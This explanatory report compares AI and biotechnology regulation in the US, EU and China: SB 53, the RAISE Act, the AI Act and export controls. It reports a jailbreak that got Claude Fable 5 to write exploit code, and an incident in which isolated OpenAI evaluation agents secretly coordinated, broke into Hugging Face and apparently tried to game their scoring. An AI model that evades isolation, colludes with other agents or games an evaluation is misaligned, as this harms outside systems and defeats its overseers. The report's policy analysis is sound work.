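# AI and biotechnology rules in the United States, the European Union and China, and the case for harmonising them

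## What is being regulated, and what would it mean to harmonise the rules?

The United States, the European Union and China each regulate two technologies that could do harm far beyond their borders: the most capable artificial intelligence models, and biological research on dangerous pathogens. The three sets of rules developed separately and differ in what triggers them, whom they bind and the consequences of breaking them. A company or laboratory that works in all three places has to follow all three sets. Harmonisation would mean making the rules the same, or equivalent, in specified respects. How much that would achieve depends on what the rules have to control, some of which moves as computer files and some as physical samples.

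### Frontier AI models and who holds the weights

A general-purpose AI model learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then carry out many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. Because the frontier keeps moving, laws often use the computing power spent on training as a rough but measurable proxy for ability, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from giving them more computing time during use. A developer can also train a small model cheaply on the output of a large one. A model below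 a computing threshold may therefore still be very capable.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. This lets them filter requests, close the account of a user who seems to be seeking a weapon, and fix a fault for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. (The term is looser than "open source", since the developer may withhold the training code and data.) Users can keep their data private, and researchers and small firms get a model they could not have afforded to train. But anyone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report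 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A duty to monitor users suits a hosted service but makes little sense for downloaded weights, so rules for developers of open-weight models have to take effect before release.

### Dual-use research and DNA made to order

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or materials could also cause harm. Much of the argument concerns gain-of-function research, which *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes as changing the genetic material of microbes, typically viruses, to give them new or enhanced capabilities. Such experiments can help scientists understand drug resistance or prepare for a pandemic, but they are also subject to ordinary laboratory accidents. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University, working alone on a vaccine for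 the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, pricked a finger with a needle and reported the accident only after falling ill. Only the student fell ill, but a similar accident with a virus that spreads easily between people could start an outbreak.

US policy uses a narrower term, dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Anyone applying such a definition must predict an experiment's result before it is done. Patrick and Barton point out that a single genetic change can alter several traits at once, such as by helping a virus replicate but making it worse at escaping the immune system.

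A laboratory can now work with a gene without a natural sample by ordering synthetic nucleic acid, which is DNA or RNA that a manufacturer makes from sequence data. The technique has become much cheaper and more accessible, and Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, warn that it could give people access to pathogens and toxins that the law forbids them to have. The usual remedy is synthesis screening, in which the supplier checks the customer and the sequence before making or shipping an order. The sequence check looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches that contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, complicate screening because no outside supplier handles each order. Rules for mail-order companies may therefore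 need a counterpart for the firms that build and sell these machines.

### From advice to a physical pathogen

General-purpose models are used in biology mainly for advice, such as explaining a procedure or suggesting why an experiment failed. They do this very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions. Three dozen leading experts, each answering some of the questions, averaged 22 per cent, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, as the Hindustan Times reported in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

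Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose whole genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. These tools can be much smaller than frontier models, so a computing threshold set with chatbots in mind may not cover them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguard.

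Someone who gets an answer or a design from an AI model still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the laboratory work before it can infect anyone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with that part. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its advantage at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no benefit. Because so few people finished, the trial can probably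 rule out only a very large effect, not a modest one.

However, a study by Anthropic, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. According to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, analysts at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND read the transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave the novices wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Better models can be expected to give better advice, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

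The physical step lets governments intervene at more than one point. They can put duties on the developer of a model, the supplier of DNA, the laboratory or whoever pays for the research. It makes sense to compare AI and biotechnology law together, because weak AI rules matter less where DNA suppliers screen every order, and a capable design tool that anyone can download makes lax screening a more serious problem.

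### Whom a rule binds

A government that wants laboratories to submit risky experiments for review can put that requirement into several legal forms, and the wording might be identical in each.

A statute is passed by a legislature and binds everyone within its scope, including private laboratories. The state can enforce it with fines or prosecution. Ministries and agencies often fill in the detail through regulations that bind in the same way. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while an EU directive requires member states to pass national laws that achieve a given result.

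An executive policy is an instruction from a government to its own agencies. It affects private parties only through powers or money those agencies already have, and a successor government can withdraw it immediately. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*.

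Executive policies often work through a funding condition, a rule that binds only those who accept government money. Faveri and colleagues contrast this "power of the purse" with the "power of the pen" that legislators and regulators use. The new US policy on high-risk research, for example, requires researchers, institutions and agencies to identify and manage the risks before any public money is awarded, according to the health department's summary, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* carried in July 2026. The sanction is the loss of a grant, so it does not affect a laboratory that is entirely privately funded.

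Standards are technical specifications, for instance of how to run a test or what a review must contain. Most are voluntary until a law makes them compulsory, and then an authority can keep a product or service that fails them off the market. A voluntary commitment, such as an AI company's published safety framework, is backed only by the company's reputation unless a contract or statute makes it binding. It may be stricter than any law, but the company can still drop it. Two jurisdictions with the same text therefore have different rules if the text is binding in one and voluntary in the other, so any plan to align them has to cover enforcement as well as wording.

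### Four ways to bring rules closer

Suppose country A requires electric kettles to switch off automatically within 60 seconds of boiling dry, country B requires them to do so within 20 seconds, and each country accepts only its own test.

Under harmonisation, the two countries agree on one limit, say 30 seconds, and both write it into law. Under mutual recognition, they keep their different limits, but each admits kettles that have passed the other's test. A narrower form of mutual recognition covers only testing. A laboratory in A tests the kettle against B's 20-second limit, and B accepts the certificate.

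Interoperability requires less, because each country keeps its own limit and its power of approval. They agree only on what "boiling dry" means, how to time it and what a test report should contain, so the manufacturer can run one test and file the result in both countries. With a baseline, both countries promise that no kettle on sale will take longer than 30 seconds. A has to tighten its law, while B can keep its 20-second limit.

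Writers in the field use these terms loosely. Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treat harmonisation as effectively the same idea. The distinctions are worth keeping because the arrangements have different effects. Full mutual recognition saves the manufacturer the most trouble, but it lets the 60-second kettle into B and rewards regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity or purchase to the place with the weakest rules. A baseline limits this arbitrage but saves the manufacturer little trouble, because B's stricter test still applies.

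Country B has a stake in country A's AI and biotechnology rules even if the two never trade. A pathogen that escapes in A can reach B without anybody importing it, and people in B can download an AI model released in A. A faulty kettle, by contrast, endangers mainly the household that bought it, so B can protect its people by stopping such kettles at the border.

### What international law already requires

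The United States, China and every EU member state already share the obligations of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. The convention has 189 states parties and only 15 articles, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *Biological Weapons Convention*. Parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of a type or in a quantity that cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. They may not transfer such agents or help anyone acquire them. Article IV obliges each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the same conduct on its territory, and Article X commits the parties to exchange materials and knowledge for peaceful ends.

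The convention applies mainly to states, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) addresses non-state actors. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds all UN members. Every state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials, police their borders and control exports, with civil or criminal penalties for breaches of the export rules.

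Alexanian and colleagues argue that both instruments already cover synthetic DNA, because the convention applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". They also surveyed national laws and found that states carry out this common duty differently. Every country they knew to have synthesis companies controlled the export of at least some nucleic acids, but many of these countries, including Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, listed only whole pathogens in their domestic rules. The US list of dangerous agents includes some nucleic acids, and Denmark and Hungary apply the EU's export list domestically.

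This variation follows from how the texts work. The convention bans a purpose, and most of the materials and methods that could serve that purpose also have peaceful uses. A laboratory that carelessly engineers a virus for a vaccine has not built a weapon and breaks no ban in either instrument. Resolution 1540 leaves the choice of laws to each state's "national procedures" and only calls for lists of controlled items where necessary. It covers technology that could be used to design a weapon only if a treaty, another multilateral arrangement or a national list names it, so an AI model is not covered until one of them names it. A state that wants AI developers to test their models, or laboratories to contain a particular virus in a particular way, has to write that rule itself.

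Attempts to add detail to the convention have mostly failed. Negotiations that began in 1994 produced a draft protocol that proposed mandatory declarations, routine visits and short-notice investigations. The Bush administration rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would hamper legitimate research and expose commercial secrets without deterring determined proliferators. The obstacle is partly practical. Patrick and Barton imagine inspectors who find scientists engineering a deadly tick-borne virus, are told it is for a vaccine, and would struggle to prove otherwise. When they wrote, the convention's support unit had four permanent staff, while the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had 500. Talks continue, and the parties decide by consensus. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the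 parties had five negotiating days left after the August 2026 session. In that time they had to agree recommendations on verification, national implementation and five other subjects for a review conference in 2027.

Each jurisdiction has meanwhile written its own rules, and the main instruments are not even of the same legal type.

| Jurisdiction | Frontier AI | High-risk biological research |
|---|---|---|
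| United States | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (state statute) | Federal policy on dangerous gain-of-function research (funding condition) |
| European Union | AI Act (EU regulation) | Directive 2009/41/EC on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms (EU directive) |
| China | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (ministerial regulation) | Biosecurity Law (statute) |

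## What must a frontier AI developer do in the United States?

The binding safety duties on frontier AI developers in the United States come mainly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. But in June 2026 it used export control law to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for all users.

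### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes both the original training run and later refinement, so a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first and 2 × 10²⁵ on the second would exceed the threshold. Because only the developer's own computing counts, a small firm that retrains another company's open-weight model probably falls outside the act, even if it removes the safeguards. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

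Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
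- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Thousands of small frauds by the same model would also fall outside it unless they formed a single incident.

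A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models used only internally. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days.

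SB 53 does not set the danger thresholds or forbid the release of a model that crosses them, so a company could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. But a company that fails to follow its framework violates the act, so its safety promises are enforceable for as long as they remain in the framework.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties also apply to open-weight models because, under the act, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment. Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of risks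 from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model qualify only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

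Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under that clause.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company follows its framework, so the act's protection of employees is important. If staff who assess or manage these risks tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not punish them. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. SB 53 does not require third-party audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had included them in an earlier bill, but the governor vetoed that bill, according to Broadband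 Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The amendments brought it close to California's law. They replaced the old test for a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also uses California's computing threshold and, almost word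 for word, California's definition of catastrophic risk. The two laws differ mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
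| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In practice, a company that operates in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. New York also leaves the company slightly less discretion. The framework must describe the company's procedures "in detail", and a developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself.

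Both states have prepared for a federal reporting rule. Each lets a state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal text then satisfies the state's reporting duty as well. This limited, one-way recognition would spare companies duplicate reports without lowering the standard.

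### The dispute over pre-emption

President Trump wants a single federal approach to replace many state AI laws, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one works indirectly. *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* (Edwards, 2026) lists its main tools. The attorney general is to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department is to review those laws and withhold federal broadband money from states whose rules conflict with national policy. Federal regulators are to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard, and officials are to draft legislation for Congress that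 would pre-empt state law.

Only that last step, or a successful lawsuit, would remove the duties in SB 53. By its own terms, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate rejected an attempt to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium that September, and it had not passed when Common Dreams reported on it in early 2026. In late September 2026 the White House and the leading developers were still saying that federal safety legislation might make sense "over time".

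The argument for pre-emption is strongest where state rules conflict, because a developer usually sells the same model across the whole country. State rules on frontier safety conflict little so far. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The order also targets other kinds of state AI law, including rules that the administration believes would force companies to build diversity goals into their models. Wiener objects that the federal government should not tell states to stand back while doing nothing itself. He has also said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has called for robust national regulation. Both sides therefore accept the case for a national rule, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether state laws should stay in force until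 Congress passes it. If Congress barred state laws without replacing them, the main binding duties specific to frontier AI would disappear.

### Early access for the government

The administration became more involved in 2026 as models grew better at finding flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asks some developers to voluntarily share their most powerful models with the government 30 days before public release. The aim is for officials to use the models to find vulnerabilities and warn banks, utilities and hospitals before attackers get the same tools. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pressed for as few as 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

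Before the text came out, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that an opaque procedure could let an administration hold back a model for political reasons. The government did little to address that concern over the summer, and on 9 September a group of advocacy organisations was still asking the president to publish the review framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

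### The bar on Claude Fable

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction on Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use either model without a licence. The directive applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use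 of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The administration imposed the restrictions because Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

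Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. During the same period, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026). Complying with such a request is formally voluntary, but a company might hesitate to refuse when it has just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market.

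The legal basis for the bar was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export office tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter covered all foreign nationals and identified no such use. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

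Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had to show that using one over the internet was an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would probably be a release. But a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and Commerce's export office had previously held that potential access to technology is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

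Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay calls this argument unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, was more favourable, describing the legal framework as at least plausible on its face. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the directive a week later, probably too soon for a ruling on the merits.

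In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation for frontier developers. Without such a statute, companies cannot tell in advance what finding would justify blocking a release, what evidence the government must produce or how quickly they could contest the decision.

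### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The companies' signatories were the chief executives of the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Anthropic (Amodei), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

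The signatories promised four layers of control, according to the one-page text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

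Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies have since accepted deadlines for carrying it out. The White House announced these after a meeting on 3 December (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

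The Accord goes further on auditing than either state's law. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, whereas the Accord's signatories have promised to hire one. But the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. A company could strengthen its promise by writing it into its SB 53 framework, because California's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company broke it.

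California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. They create a register that anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must join from 2029, forbid auditors to evaluate their own earlier work, and offer a voluntary state credential. Newsom later ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

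A new federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. According to the Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes that the task force consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The two state laws cover only some of these events.

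### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit

The Accord's promise about breaking into computer systems followed incidents such as one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI about its testing.

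SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this. The published accounts do not describe deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk, so the only category that could apply is the one for models that deceive their developer. Secret coordination among agents that were supposed to be isolated might fit that category. The state would have to show that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The parties could also dispute whether a cybersecurity evaluation is a test "designed to elicit this behavior", which the act excludes. If the state proved a failure to report, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

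California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, goes beyond reporting. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court could have to decide how much care a developer owes to outsiders while it is still testing a model, and whether it is liable when its agents carry out an intrusion without being instructed to. A ruling against OpenAI would give developers a reason to secure their tests whatever their own frameworks say. It would also leave judges to work out the standard of care case by case, after the harm has happened.

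A developer such as OpenAI can meet every publication and reporting deadline in SB 53 and still be liable for the damage its model does, because the act states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing legal remedies.

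## What must a frontier AI developer do in the European Union?

The European Union regulates frontier developers through a single statute, the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). It binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The act covers smaller models than California's SB 53 and requires developers to reduce the risks they find, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish a plan and follow it. Lawyers disagree about how far the act governs a model that its developer is still testing, and the answer could decide the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

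### Duties of every provider

The act separates a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is the finished product built on it, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The company that places a model on the market under its own name is its provider. Article 53, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires every provider to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it over if the authorities ask;
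- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs by rights holders;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

These rules cover many companies. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). This compute threshold is a thousandth of California's.

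Open-weight models get a partial exemption. The first two duties do not apply if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and basic information about the architecture and use. The provider must still meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a frontier open-weight model has the same duties as a company that keeps its weights private.

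A firm that retrains someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The guidelines suggest treating the firm as a provider if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less than that, so a firm that removes them would probably not be subject to these duties, much as in California.

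Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

### The 10²⁵ presumption

The act imposes further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, this definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and it could include harm that builds up through many small events.

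Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class, regardless of its developer's revenue, if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. A language model processes its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) accounts for about six arithmetic operations: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. This gives a standard approximation:

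training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The model is above the EU threshold but uses less than a fifth of the computation that would bring it under SB 53. Training it on only 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. The threshold applies to cumulative computation, so a further 5 × 10²³ operations of refinement would push the model over it. For a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation counts only the active ones.

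The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold. The Commission can change it through secondary legislation unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, but the threshold in force in July 2026 was still 10²⁵.

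A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which lets it cover a small model that learned its abilities from a larger one. California's statute has no equivalent to this designation power.

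### Evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the models' development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on against intrusion and theft.

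The duty to mitigate has no direct counterpart in SB 53. In the EU, the Commission can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company has kept all its promises.

The definition of a serious incident is broader too. It includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But an incident must lead to one of these harms, directly or indirectly. On the act's wording alone, a theft of model weights that has not yet led to any of them might not qualify.

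### The Code of Practice

Phrases such as "state of the art" and "undue delay" are too vague for an engineer to act on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

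A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess four risks for every such model:

- helping people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- people losing control of the model;
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The company must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. Before release, it writes down what level of risk it would accept and how it will measure the risk. As in California, the company chooses the level. Under the Code, however, it promises not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

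The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it to Brussels within five days, even if California required no report because nobody had died or been injured.

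Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. The Code is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Code's statement that it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until Europe's standards bodies produce a formal technical standard. Complying with that standard would create a legal presumption that the provider has met its duties. The recitals of a 2026 amendment to the act confirm that following the Code creates no such presumption, so the Commission could still find against a signatory. Companies that do not sign have the same duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

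Signing the Code has practical benefits. The Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties in that chapter.

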